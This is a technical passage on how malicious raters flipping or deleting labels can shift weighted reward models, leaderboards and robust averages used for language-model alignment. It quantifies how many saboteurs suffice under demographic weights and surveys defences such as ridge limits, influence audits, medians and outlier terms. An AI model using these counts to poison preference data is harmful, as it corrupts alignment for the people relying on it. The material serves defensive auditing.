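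In the standing example, suppose the analyst scales the features so that $D = 1$ and sets $\lambda$ to 0.01. A rater in the targeted stratum who switches every label can then move the coefficients by at most 0.1 without weights, 0.5 under population shares and 2.5 under equal voice. For a rater outside the stratum, the limits are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.05. Since no feature difference is longer than 1, the same limits apply to the change in the reward gap between any two answers. One rater in the stratum could raise an answer's predicted chance of winning from 50% to at most 52% without weights, 62% under population shares and 92% under equal voice.

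### How close a rater comes to the limit

The actual movement depends on who else has judged the feature. Consider two versions of the standing pool. In one, every comparison differs by 1 in a feature such as politeness. In the other, only the targeted stratum's comparisons do, perhaps because the feature concerns a language that only those 20 raters speak, and their comparisons differ in nothing else. In both versions, 75% of the raters in each stratum who judge the feature favour it. One of its supporters in the targeted stratum then switches every label:

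| Weighting | Limit on the movement | Movement, feature in every comparison | Movement, feature only in the stratum's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Population shares | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Equal voice | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The movement in the shared feature grows almost in proportion to the rater's weight, as it does for a simple vote. The movement in the stratum's own feature is larger but grows much more slowly, because the rater is one of 20 people who judge that feature under every weighting, and giving all 20 more weight mainly reduces the relative effect of the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, this movement would be 0.25 in all three rows.

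The number of raters needed to reverse a coefficient's sign shows the same contrast. For the stratum's own feature, it takes six of its 15 supporters, whatever the weights. For the shared feature, it takes 251 raters without weights, 206 under population shares and 11 under equal voice. Upweighting a small stratum thus gives its malicious raters more control over how the whole population's reward model scores shared features. They already had strong control over the features that only their own group judges, because so few people judge them.

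### The bias that the ridge adds

A stronger ridge tightens the limit on every rater, malicious or honest. It also pulls every coefficient towards zero. If the data alone supply curvature $C$ in some direction, the ridge removes a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{C+\lambda}$$

from the coefficient in that direction. The damage from one rater, measured as a fraction of the limit $wD/\lambda$, follows the same expression when $D = 1$ and the rater's comparisons all point in that direction. A rater therefore comes close to the limit only where the ridge has already erased most of what the honest raters said.

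Without a ridge, the coefficient in both versions of the pool would be 1.10, the log-odds of 75%. The table shows the fitted coefficient, with no sabotage, for several ridge strengths:

| Ridge strength | Limit per targeted-stratum rater, population shares | Shared feature | Stratum's own feature, no weights | Stratum's own feature, population shares | Stratum's own feature, equal voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
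| 0 | none | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Under population shares, a ridge of 0.01 removes 5% of the shared coefficient but a third of the small stratum's own. A ridge of 0.1 would limit the movement each rater can cause to 0.05, but it would leave less than a fifth of the stratum's expressed preference. Raising the stratum's weight restores much of this preference but also loosens the limit on each rater.

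The ridge also gives little protection against a collapse, since it shrinks coefficients toward zero, as the outliers do. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) illustrates this combined effect with the lasso, a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Adding five and then ten outliers shrank the coefficient of the one relevant feature. When the model also included 999 irrelevant features, the lasso soon failed to distinguish the relevant one from noise. An alternative is to give each suspect comparison its own correction term, which absorbs a surprising label instead of shrinking every coefficient.

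### Rank, remove and refit

The limit covers the worst conceivable data. To find out how fragile a particular reward model is, the auditor can use the influence formula to choose which raters to test:

1. Fit the model with the demographic weights and choose a result to test, such as the gap between two answers or the average gap over a set of test pairs. Write $v$ for the corresponding feature difference.
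2. Solve for $a = H^{-1}v$. This takes one calculation, however many raters there are.
3. For each comparison, calculate $-t_i c_i\,(a\cdot z_i)$, the predicted effect of switching its label. Multiply this by $1-q_i$ for the effect of removing it.
4. Add up the predicted effects for each rater and sort the raters by the total in the direction that would cause the failure.
5. Switch or remove the top few raters, refit the model and compare the result with the original. Repeat with more raters until the failure occurs.

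When switching labels, the auditor can flip only those predicted to push the result towards the failure, as a malicious rater would. Removal tests whether the current result depends on a few people, who might already be malicious, while switching shows what those people could have done. In the 52–48 vote under population shares, reversing the result takes five switches but nine removals if the remaining raters keep their old weights. If the auditor recomputes the weights after each removal, the other members of the removed rater's stratum gain weight, which changes the number of removals needed.

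In the example where the stratum has its own feature and the weights follow population shares, the formula predicts that five switches will lower the coefficient by 0.78, and the actual drop after refitting is 0.74. The error can be much larger when several raters' labels support the same estimate, as when two raters recorded a weak model's only wins. Removing either win lowers the model's score by about 0.7, but removing both leaves it without a finite score. Statisticians call this masking. Removing one rater at a time and recalculating the influences after each refit can detect some of these cases.

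Many honest raters in the targeted stratum will rank near the top of the list, because each has several times the weight of a rater outside the stratum and unusual opinions produce large residuals. A high rank is therefore not evidence of sabotage. The auditor can use the list to decide whose labels to check, but deleting everyone on it would remove the people the weights were supposed to represent.

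### The test on leaderboards

Huang and colleagues ran the largest published test of this kind on preference data. Besides the Chatbot Arena and MT-bench votes, they examined three other public leaderboards, one each for image interpretation, web search and website building. They added professional basketball and tennis results for comparison. Some leaderboards used a language model as the judge instead of a person.

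The table shows how many votes or matches had to be deleted to change first place. The last column repeats the test for a ranking based on confidence intervals. Several models can share first place in that ranking, so a change means that any model joined or left the top group.

| Data set | Judge | Votes or matches | Deletions to change first place | Share of the data | Deletions to change the top group |
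|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
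| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | – |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Confidence intervals made most of the rankings harder to change but didn't make them safe from targeted deletions. The intervals describe how much a result would vary if a different random sample had voted, whereas the deletion test removes the most damaging votes from the actual sample. On Search Arena, the top group was even easier to change than first place, because a single model entering or leaving the group counted as a change.

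Deleting three votes also changed which models were in Chatbot Arena's top five, and deleting one changed the top ten. Close competition explains much of this sensitivity. After Huang and colleagues removed every comparison involving the second-placed model, changing first place required 38 deletions instead of 2. It required 63 after they removed the models in second to fifth place.

The refit confirmed that first place changed in all nine data sets. Checking a leaderboard of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop. The influence formula in the paper's appendix contains a factor of $p(1-p)$ that the usual formula for logistic regression lacks. The factor is probably a misprint, but an auditor who copied it would rank upsets far too low and might miss the most damaging votes.

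These results do not test the effect of demographic weights. Huang and colleagues used no such weights, deleted votes rather than switching them, and counted votes rather than raters. One person may have cast several of the influential votes, so fewer people than votes might be enough to change the leader.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how much label flipping is needed to produce a chosen reward function. It finds that much less flipping can be needed when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons.

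### Where the linear theory stops

The influence formula and the ridge limit both assume that the features stay fixed. This holds if the developer freezes the network and fits only its last layer, and the limit then applies exactly to that layer. If the developer trains the whole network, a switched label can also change the features, and the objective is no longer convex. It may have many local minima, some of them nearly flat, so $H^{-1}$ can be very large or meaningless, and refitting on the same data can give a different solution.

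Influence estimates can still be useful for neural reward models. According to *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), they can detect complex biases among raters and help non-expert raters label more like experts. Neither task requires the estimates to predict the exact effect of a large change.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tested a much larger change. They trained a reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 74,508 preference pairs and wanted to reduce its bias towards long, heavily formatted answers. They estimated how a small change in each pair's weight would affect the model's losses on a benchmark. To do this, they sampled many sets of parameters close to the trained ones and measured how the loss on each pair covaried with the benchmark losses, which avoided inverting a Hessian. They then calculated weights that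 should produce the desired shift to first order, and retrained the model with them.

The benchmark has a hard part, where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and an easy part, where the better answer is. Accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on the hard part and fell from 88% to 74% on the easy part, as intended. But the weights had moved far beyond the range where a first-order calculation should work. Their standard deviation was 0.56 around an average of about 1, and 5% were negative, which Wang and colleagues handled by switching the labels on those pairs. They conclude that the linear theory supplied only the direction of the change. Moving the weights this far in that direction still helped, but this is an empirical finding that the theory doesn't guarantee.

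Demographic weights can be just as large a change. In the standing example, with the average weight set to 1, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.57 under population shares and 3.4 under equal voice. An auditor should therefore train the reward model with the demographic weights first and estimate influences on that model, which is safer than calculating them on the unweighted model and scaling them up by the weight ratio. Four malicious raters who switch 2% of the weight are a much smaller change from that starting point, so the linear prediction is more likely to be right.

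Wang and colleagues also found a side effect on harmless prompts that a model should answer, where accuracy on the easy part of the benchmark fell by 44 percentage points. They traced much of the fall to 2,112 pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The calculation had treated these pairs as examples of length bias and cut their average weight to 0.27. Setting their weights back to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13 points and kept the improvement on the hard part. This was a remove-and-refit audit in reverse, on pairs grouped by content. The same procedure would work for pairs grouped by rater or stratum, although they recorded neither malicious raters nor demographic weights.

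Refitting a neural reward model is noisier than refitting a leaderboard. When Wang and colleagues trained the original model five times on the same data with different random seeds, its accuracy on the hard part had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the difference between the average of five runs before a change and five after it would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. An auditor could easily miss a one-point shift caused by a few raters, or mistake random variation for such a shift. Using the same seeds before and after may reduce the noise.

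The method also requires a lot of computation. Estimating the effects of all the pairs took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and every new set of weights required another training run. The weights calculated on the 9B model also improved other models' accuracy on the hard part, by 16 points in a smaller Gemma model and 14 in a larger one, but by only 3 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor could probably use a small model to choose which raters to test in a larger one from the same family, but would then have to retrain the larger model to confirm the result.

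## Weighted medians, trimmed means and regularised medians

When each rater gives an answer a single score, the analyst can choose how to combine the scores without fitting a model. The weighted mean is the most fragile option, because one rater of any weight can move it arbitrarily far if scores have no limit. Weighted medians and weighted trimmed means ignore extreme scores. They tolerate a fixed share of corrupted weight, so they tolerate fewer malicious raters in the upweighted group as the weight ratio rises.

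### The weighted median

To find a weighted median, the analyst sorts the raters by score and adds up their weights from the lowest score until the total reaches one half. The score at that point minimises the weighted sum of distances

$$\sum_r w_r\,|x_r - \theta|$$

where $x_r$ is the score from rater $r$. This second description leads to a short proof of robustness. Suppose malicious raters hold a corrupted weight of $c$, and take any $\theta$ above the highest honest score. Raising $\theta$ further moves it away from every honest score, which adds $1-c$ to the sum per unit of movement. It may also move $\theta$ towards the malicious scores, which subtracts at most $c$. The slope of the sum is therefore at least

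$$(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c$$

If $c$ is below one half, the slope is positive, so the minimum cannot lie above the honest scores. By symmetry, it cannot lie below them either. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* uses the same reasoning for a related estimator. If $c$ is one half or more, the malicious raters can all report the same enormous score, and that score minimises the sum.

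The weight breakdown point is thus one half under any weighting. Counting from the heaviest rater down turns this into a number of people:

| Weighting | Targeted stratum's share of the weight | Weight ratio | Fewest raters who can break the weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 | 500 |
| Population shares | 10% | 5.4 | 456 |
| – | 25% | 16 | 347 |
| – | 40% | 33 | 184 |
| Equal voice | 50% | 49 | 20 |
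| – | 90% | 441 | 12 |
| Limit | 100% | infinite | 10 |

Under population shares, the targeted stratum carries too little weight to break the median alone. Under equal voice, the adversary needs nobody from the majority. In the limit, the majority has no weight and half of the stratum is enough. (At a very large but finite ratio the count is 11, since ten raters carry slightly less than half. The counts of 500, 20 and 10 are exact ties, which break the median if the analyst takes the midpoint of the tied values.)

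Malicious raters can move the median without breaking it. If the new median is $z$, at least half of the weight now lies at or above $z$. At most $c$ of that weight is malicious, so at least $\frac12 - c$ was already there before the attack. A corrupted weight of $c$ can therefore push the median no higher than the original scores' weighted quantile at $\frac12 + c$, and no lower than the one at $\frac12 - c$. If the adversary replaces the whole targeted stratum under population shares, the median stays between the original 40th and 60th percentiles. For bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of one point, it moves by at most about a quarter of a point.

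For a small attack on a bounded scale, the median may be no better than the mean. Four malicious raters in the targeted stratum can move this median by up to 0.05 points, while raising four scores from 4 to 7 moves the weighted mean by 0.06. The median does better when scores have no limit or the attack is much larger.

### Uneven weights in other medians

Weighted medians can lose robustness in the same way when the weights have nothing to do with demography. *Weighted M-estimators for multivariate clustered data* simulates 100 observations in ten clusters, nine with four observations and one with 64. Observations in the same cluster resemble one another, so a large cluster contains less information than its size suggests. The weights that give the most precise estimate therefore favour the small clusters. When the correlation within clusters is 0.8, each observation in a small cluster gets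 about 2.5 times the average weight. About 21 of the 100 observations then carry half the weight, compared with 50 under equal weights. The paper concludes that the most efficient weights lower the breakdown point.

*Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* estimates the size of random noise with a weighted median that gives more weight to observations far from the centre. With normally distributed noise, the breakdown point is about 24% instead of 50%, because the heaviest 24% of the observations carry half of the weight. Shrinking the outer weights raises the breakdown point to almost 49%, but shrinking them further gives a few observations near the centre disproportionate influence.

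The Kemeny median of a set of rankings also has a weighted version. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* bounds how far it can move when the adversary replaces some rankings and the honest raters still hold more weight than the malicious ones. Let $S$ be the smallest weighted sum of distances that any ranking can achieve to the honest rankings. The movement is at most

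$$\frac{4S}{\text{honest weight} - \text{corrupted weight}}$$

In the paper's example, one rater has a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1. They rank five options, and each of their rankings differs from the median on one pair. Replacing a rater of weight 1 changes the median on at most five pairs, but the bound rises to 12 pairs if the adversary replaces the rater of weight 2. Five options form only ten pairs, so a bound of 12 doesn't limit how much the median can change.

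### One vote per rater

A rater who only picks between A and B gives a score of 1 for A or 0 for B. The weighted median of these scores is 1 if A's supporters carry more than half of the weight and 0 if B's do. This is the weighted majority, so reversing the result takes the same number of malicious raters as it does with a weighted mean. The median also hides the size of A's lead, because it is 1 whether A leads 52–48 or 95–5.

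Trimming makes matters slightly worse. Suppose the analyst discards the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the weight and averages the rest. This removes equal weight from A's supporters and B's, so A's share $p$ becomes

$$\frac{p - 0.05}{0.9}$$

A share of 52% becomes 52.2%, and each switched vote moves the result 11% further than before. The result still crosses one half at the same point, so it takes the same number of switched votes to reverse it.

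When raters choose between two options, a malicious vote is no more extreme than an honest one, so there are no outliers for a robust average to remove. Scales with a few steps have the same weakness. The median on a seven-point scale is above 4 only if at least half of the weight is above 4, so each step is a majority vote. Suppose strata are weighted by population share, with 52% of the weight at 4 and 48% at 5. If five raters in the targeted stratum switch from 4 to 5, the median moves by a whole point, while the weighted mean moves by 0.025.

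### The weighted trimmed mean

Trimming helps when scores can be extreme. The analyst sorts the scores, removes a share $\alpha$ of the total weight from each end, and takes the weighted mean of what remains. If the cut falls within one rater's weight, the analyst removes only the part beyond the cut.

Scores above the honest range carry at most the corrupted weight $c$, and so do scores below it. If $c$ is no larger than $\alpha$, trimming removes all of these scores and the estimate stays within the honest range. If $c$ exceeds $\alpha$, the malicious raters can all report the same enormous score. Trimming then leaves a weight of $c - \alpha$ on that score, which lets the adversary move the mean as far as they like.

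With 5% trimming at each end, the estimate withstands 50 malicious raters without demographic weights and fails at the 51st. Under population shares, ten raters in the targeted stratum carry exactly 5% of the weight, so the 11th malicious rater there breaks the estimate. Under equal voice, the third breaks it. For the estimate to hold when every rater in the stratum is malicious, the analyst must trim at least the stratum's full share from each end, which discards a fifth of the weight under population shares and all of it under equal voice.

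The analyst could trim by head count instead of by weight, dropping the 50 lowest and 50 highest scores. An adversary would then need 51 raters to break the estimate under any weighting. But the targeted stratum has only 20 members, so if they all hold an unusual view, trimming by head count can remove all of them. Trimming 5% of the weight from one end removes at most half of the stratum under population shares.

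### Taking the median within each stratum

The analyst can also take the median within each stratum first, so that the 20 raters are compared only with one another. The analyst then combines the stratum medians with a weighted mean or another weighted median.

When the overall estimate is a weighted mean of stratum medians, ten malicious raters in the targeted stratum break that stratum's median, and the resulting error shifts the overall estimate in proportion to the stratum's share. The count is 10 under every weighting because the raters in a stratum have equal weights. Raising the stratum's share only increases the damage once its median is broken. Suppose all the honest raters in the stratum give a 4 on a seven-point scale. Eleven malicious raters who report 7 move the stratum's median to 7, which raises the overall estimate by 0.3 under population shares. The same eleven would raise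 a plain weighted mean by only 0.165.

The effect is clearer with votes, where 1 is a vote for A and 0 is a vote against. If the stratum splits 11–9 for A, its median is 1. If two raters switch away from A, the split becomes 9–11 and the median falls to 0, which lowers A's overall share by ten percentage points. With a plain weighted mean, the same two switches lower it by one point.

With two strata that carry 10% and 90% of the weight, a weighted median of the stratum medians always equals the majority's median. Breaking it takes 490 raters from the majority, but the small stratum has no influence on the estimate. Under equal voice, the two medians carry equal weight, so the estimate is their midpoint and ten raters can break it.

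Here are the counts for the standing example:

| Estimator | No weights | Ratio 5.4 | Ratio 49 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% at each end | 51 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 101 | 21 | 5 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% at each end | 251 | 184 | 11 | 6 |
| Weighted median | 500 | 456 | 20 | 10 |
| Weighted mean of stratum medians | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
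| Weighted median of stratum medians | 490 | 490 | 10 | 10 |

More strata would make the median of medians less one-sided. Suppose ten strata each stand for a tenth of the population, one with 20 raters and the others with 108 or 109 each. The adversary has to capture half of the raters in each of five strata, which takes 229 raters if he picks the smallest strata. A weighted median of all the individual scores takes 455, about twice as many, because he has to capture every rater in those five strata.

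### Limiting how far one rater can move the result

A single rater can move the median a long way even when its breakdown point is high. Suppose 500 raters give an answer a score of 0, 500 give it a 6, and the analyst breaks the tie by taking the value closest to zero. The median is 0. If one more rater reports 6, the median jumps to 6. The estimate hasn't broken down, because 6 is still within the range of honest scores, but one rater in 1,001 has moved it from one end of that range to the other.

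*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of example to argue for a different security property, Lipschitz resilience. The paper studies systems with so many options that most raters score only a few, and some options may have no honest scores. On such an option, one malicious rater sets both the mean and the median. Robustness to a malicious minority doesn't help there, because malicious raters are the majority on that option. Lipschitz resilience limits each rater's effect whatever the others do. A rater of weight $w$ who joins or leaves may move the estimate by at most $Lw$, where the designer chooses $L$.

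The weights in this definition, called voting rights, don't have to sum to 1. In the standing example, multiplying every weight by 1,000 gives each rater a voting right of 1 when there are no demographic weights. Under population shares, the voting right becomes 5 in the targeted stratum and 0.92 outside it, compared with 25 and 0.51 under equal voice.

Their quadratically regularised median adds a penalty for moving away from zero:

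$$\mathrm{QrMed}_L(w,x) = \arg\min_z\;\Big\{\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_r w_r\,|z - x_r|\Big\}$$

The proof of resilience is the same as for the ridge bound for reward models, with a ridge of strength $1/L$. A rater who joins or leaves changes the slope of the sum by at most $w$, so the estimate moves by at most $Lw$. A rater who stays but changes a score from very low to very high can move it by up to $2Lw$. As $L$ grows, the penalty weakens and the estimate approaches the ordinary median, which has no such bound on how far one rater can move it.

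Setting the slope to zero shows where the estimate settles. Unless it coincides with one of the scores,

$$z = L \times (\text{voting rights above } z - \text{voting rights below } z)$$

In the example with 500 zeros and 500 sixes, let $L$ be 0.1. The estimate is 0 before the extra rater joins. Afterwards, the voting rights above the estimate exceed those below it by 1, so it rises to 0.1 instead of 6. It rises to 0.5 if the new rater has a voting right of 5, and to 2.5 if the voting right is 25. The limit on how far one rater can move the estimate grows in direct proportion to that rater's demographic weight, so under equal voice one rater in the targeted stratum can still do a lot of damage.

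Honest raters face the same limit. If they all give a score of 2, the estimate reaches 2 only when their total voting right is at least 2/0.1 = 20. Under population shares, that takes 22 raters outside the targeted stratum or four inside it. Ten raters from outside would bring the estimate only to 0.92. Four malicious raters in the stratum can also lift an option that nobody else has scored to 2. Zero should therefore be a sensible default, so an analyst with a seven-point scale could first subtract 4 from every score.

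The analyst must also avoid rescaling the weights separately for each option. If the weights on every option sum to the same total, an option's only rater gets that whole total, and the limit no longer depends on how many people have judged the option.

### A mean that tightens when few have voted

The pull towards zero and the median's indifference to how far away a score lies are drawbacks when most raters are honest. Allouah and colleagues therefore also propose a Lipschitz-robustified mean. Let $W$ be the total voting right of everyone who scored the option. The analyst computes a regularised median with a quarter of the usual $L$, pulls every score into an interval around it, and takes the weighted mean:

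$$\mathrm{LrMean}_L = \frac{1}{W}\sum_r w_r\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(x_r;\; \mathrm{QrMed}_{L/4} \pm \frac{LW}{4}\Big)$$

A score inside the interval stays as it is, and a score outside it moves to the nearer end. Removing a rater of voting right $w$ then affects the result in three ways. The centre of the interval moves by at most $Lw/4$. Its half-width changes by $Lw/4$. The loss of the rater's own clipped score moves the mean by at most twice the half-width times the rater's share of the weight, which is

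$$2\cdot\frac{LW}{4}\cdot\frac{w}{W} = \frac{Lw}{2}$$

The three add up to $Lw$.

The clipping interval widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and the total voting right is at least $8\Delta/L$, the result is exactly the weighted mean. On a seven-point scale centred on zero, $\Delta$ is 3, so with $L$ = 0.1 the threshold is 240. An answer scored by the entire standing pool has a total of 1,000, so its estimate is the weighted mean and the shift counts are the same as before. The method offers extra protection only for answers that few raters have scored. With a total voting right of 20, for instance, the interval extends just 0.5 on each side of the centre.

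Allouah and colleagues combine the two estimators in an algorithm that also corrects for some raters scoring more harshly than others. They tested it on synthetic data with 150 raters and 300 options. Honest raters scored about 8% of the options, while malicious raters gave identical random scores to all of them. With $L$ = 0.1, the algorithm recovered the true scores only slightly less well than an unlimited version when everyone was honest, and much better when some raters were malicious. A smaller $L$ requires more raters, because the number that guarantees recovery of a unanimous preference is proportional to $1/L$. The simulation gave every rater the same voting right, so it doesn't show how the algorithm performs with demographic weights.

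### The honest minority

An analyst upweights a small stratum because its members may see things differently from the majority. A robust average protects the estimate by giving less influence to scores that differ from the majority's. One objection is that this discounts the views of the people the weights were meant to represent.

Suppose all 20 raters in the targeted stratum honestly give an answer a 7, and the other 980 give it a 3. Under population shares, the weighted mean is 3.4. Trimming 5% of the weight from each end lowers it to 3.22. Trimming 10% from each end lowers it to 3, which is also the weighted median and the estimate without the stratum.

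No estimator that uses only scores, weights and strata can distinguish a stratum taken over by malicious raters from an honest one with the same scores. Twenty malicious raters who all report 7 produce the same data as 20 honest raters who all report 7, so the estimate must be the same in both cases. An estimator that stays at 3 after the takeover must also stay at 3 when the whole stratum honestly reports 7. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs other evidence, such as proof of who the raters are.

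The objection has less force when opinions overlap. Suppose scores within each group are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of one point. If the stratum's average is one point above the majority's, the stratum raises the weighted median by 0.09 and the weighted mean by 0.10. If the gap is three points, it raises the median by 0.14 and the mean by 0.30. The median therefore moves almost as much as the mean when disagreement is mild but soon levels off as the gap grows, so using the median reduces the stratum's influence most on the questions where it differs most.

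A weighted mean of stratum medians addresses the objection. In the example of sevens and threes, it gives 3.4, because no one in the stratum is an outlier within it. However, ten malicious raters can break it. It also overrules a minority within the stratum, so the same objection applies on a smaller scale.

### When a weighted mean does better

Robust averages can also reject honest contributions in machine learning, where participants may hold very different data. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a weighted mean with several robust alternatives, including the trimmed mean, in decentralised learning. Each participant, or agent, trains a copy of a model on its own data, sends it to its neighbours in a network and combines the copies it receives, without a central server. Poisoned agents follow the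 procedure but train on false labels.

The comparison depends on two measures of contamination. The global rate $\delta$ is the fraction of all agents that are poisoned. The local rate $\delta_{\max}$ is the highest fraction of poisoned agents in any honest agent's neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. A third quantity, $\xi$, measures heterogeneity, as the largest gap between the update that one honest agent's data calls for and the honest average. When the honest agents' data differ so much that false labels distort an update by about the same amount, the errors are of the order of

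$$\text{weighted mean: } \delta^2\xi^2 \qquad\qquad \text{best robust method: } \delta_{\max}^2\,\xi^2$$

The error here is the squared slope of the honest agents' average loss at the models that training visits. It is zero if training settles at a minimum of that loss. The second formula covers "majority-dominant" robust methods, which return the honest agents' value whenever those agents all agree and outnumber the rest. The trimmed mean is one of these methods, but its guaranteed error is larger than that of the best one.

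The weighted mean therefore does better when the poisoned agents are concentrated around some honest ones, so that $\delta$ is smaller than $\delta_{\max}$. Peng and colleagues find that it can also do better when the poisoned agents split the honest network into separate parts, or when honest agents have few honest neighbours and a high local contamination rate. In those networks the robust methods can lose their guarantee, while the error bound for the weighted mean doesn't depend on the shape of the network.

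The experiments trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and on photographs, using ten agents, one of them poisoned. The poisoned agent reversed the order of its labels, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. When every agent had a similar mix of images, the robust methods worked well, and on one network some of them beat the weighted mean. With moderately different data, two robust methods were the most accurate on the best-connected network. When each agent had entirely different classes of images, the weighted mean was best or among the best, and several robust methods, including the trimmed mean, lost much of their accuracy in a network where a third of one honest agent's neighbourhood was poisoned.

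These results support the weighted mean less strongly for a rater pool, where one analyst usually collects all the preferences. This is equivalent to a fully connected network, so the local and global rates are equal and the two errors are of the same order. The choice therefore depends on constants that the formulas leave out.

In Peng and colleagues' network, the weights determine how much each neighbour influences each agent, and they are balanced so that every agent counts equally in the overall average. Demographic weights deliberately make some raters count more than others. In a central pool, false labels shift the slope of the training objective by at most the corrupted weight times the distortion per unit of weight, so the corrupted weight replaces $\delta$ and the error bound grows with the square of that weight. Compared with an unweighted pool, weighting by population share multiplies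 the corrupted weight of a few malicious raters in the targeted stratum by 5, and equal voice multiplies it by 25, so the bound grows by factors of 25 and 625. The bound assumes that the adversary can falsify only labels, so it doesn't cover raters who write their own prompts.

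## Preference fits that discount suspect labels

Several methods keep the Bradley–Terry likelihood but reduce the influence of votes that look improbable, such as a vote for B when the fitted rewards give A a 95% chance of beating B. A median limits the influence of extreme scores, but a choice between two answers is never extreme, so these methods use improbability instead. How well they protect a weighted pool depends on where the analyst applies the demographic weights and on whether the malicious labels look improbable at all.

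### An outlier term for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R³M, which gives every comparison its own correction $\delta_i$. Let $g_i$ be the reward gap in favour of the answer that the rater picked. The model then gives the label a probability of $\sigma(g_i + \delta_i)$, so a large correction can account for a surprising label without any change in the rewards. Each unit of correction costs a penalty $\kappa$, and the analyst minimises

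$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(g_i+\delta_i)}\big) + \kappa\,|\delta_i|$$

summed over all comparisons. A penalty on absolute size, known as an ℓ1 penalty, sets most of the corrections to exactly zero. For fixed rewards, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\big\{0,\; \log(1/\kappa - 1) - g_i\big\}$$

Before any correction, the label's probability is $q_i = \sigma(g_i)$. The correction is zero when $q_i$ is at least $1-\kappa$. Otherwise, it raises the probability to $1-\kappa$. A label's pull on the rewards in its own direction equals one minus its probability, so with the correction it is the smaller of $1-q_i$ and $\kappa$.

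The cap can be loose. Bukharin and colleagues tried penalties between 0.65 and 0.85 in their language-model experiments. An uncapped pull never exceeds 1, so these settings reduce it by at most 35%.

### Where the demographic weight enters

In a weighted pool, comparison $i$ has weight $c_i$, which multiplies its loss. The analyst must decide whether the weight should multiply the penalty too. Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta_i$ to zero gives the pull in each case:

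$$\text{common penalty } \kappa_0:\ \min\{c_i(1-q_i),\ \kappa_0\} \qquad\quad \text{scaled penalty } c_i\kappa:\ c_i\min\{1-q_i,\ \kappa\}$$

A common penalty caps each label's pull on the estimate at $\kappa_0$ regardless of its weight, whereas a scaled penalty sets the cap at $c_i\kappa$, which rises with the weight.

Suppose each rater in the standing example makes one comparison, and a malicious rater gives a label to which the fit assigns a probability of 10%. Let the common penalty be 0.0005, half the average rater's weight, and let $\kappa$ be 0.5 in the scaled version. Under population shares, the pulls are:

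| Method | Rater in the targeted stratum | Rater outside it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier term | 0.0045 | 0.00083 | 5.4 |
| Common penalty | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Scaled penalty | 0.0025 | 0.00046 | 5.4 |

The scaled penalty nearly halves both pulls and leaves the targeted stratum's advantage intact. The common penalty removes the advantage, but it also removes most of the demographic weighting. At even odds, an honest label from the stratum would have a pull of 0.0025, but the cap cuts this to 0.0005. A label from outside the stratum has a pull of 0.00046, which is already under the cap.

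The reversal counts follow the same pattern. In a contest where the targeted stratum splits 10–10 and the other raters split 512–468, A leads by about 52–48. Five switched votes in the stratum reverse the result under population shares, and the same five are enough with the scaled penalty. With the common penalty, a reversal takes 22 switched votes, from the stratum's ten supporters of A and 12 outsiders. In an unweighted pool, it would take 23.

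Honest raters lose the same power. If everyone in the stratum prefers B and 54% of the others prefer A, B wins with 51.4% of the weight under population shares, but A wins under the common penalty.

### Large feature differences

Neither penalty limits the features, so the analyst still has to limit leverage separately. Even with the common penalty, one pair with a feature difference of 50 can shift a reward model as much as 50 pairs with capped labels and a feature difference of 1.

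Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the raters' picks without fitting a separate reward model. An answer's implied reward depends on how much training has raised its probability compared with a reference model. When this reward is linear in the features, flipping a label changes the slope of its loss by a fixed multiple of the feature difference between the two answers, whatever the current coefficients. The analyst can therefore use the features to calculate the potential damage from each pair before training, without knowing which labels are false.

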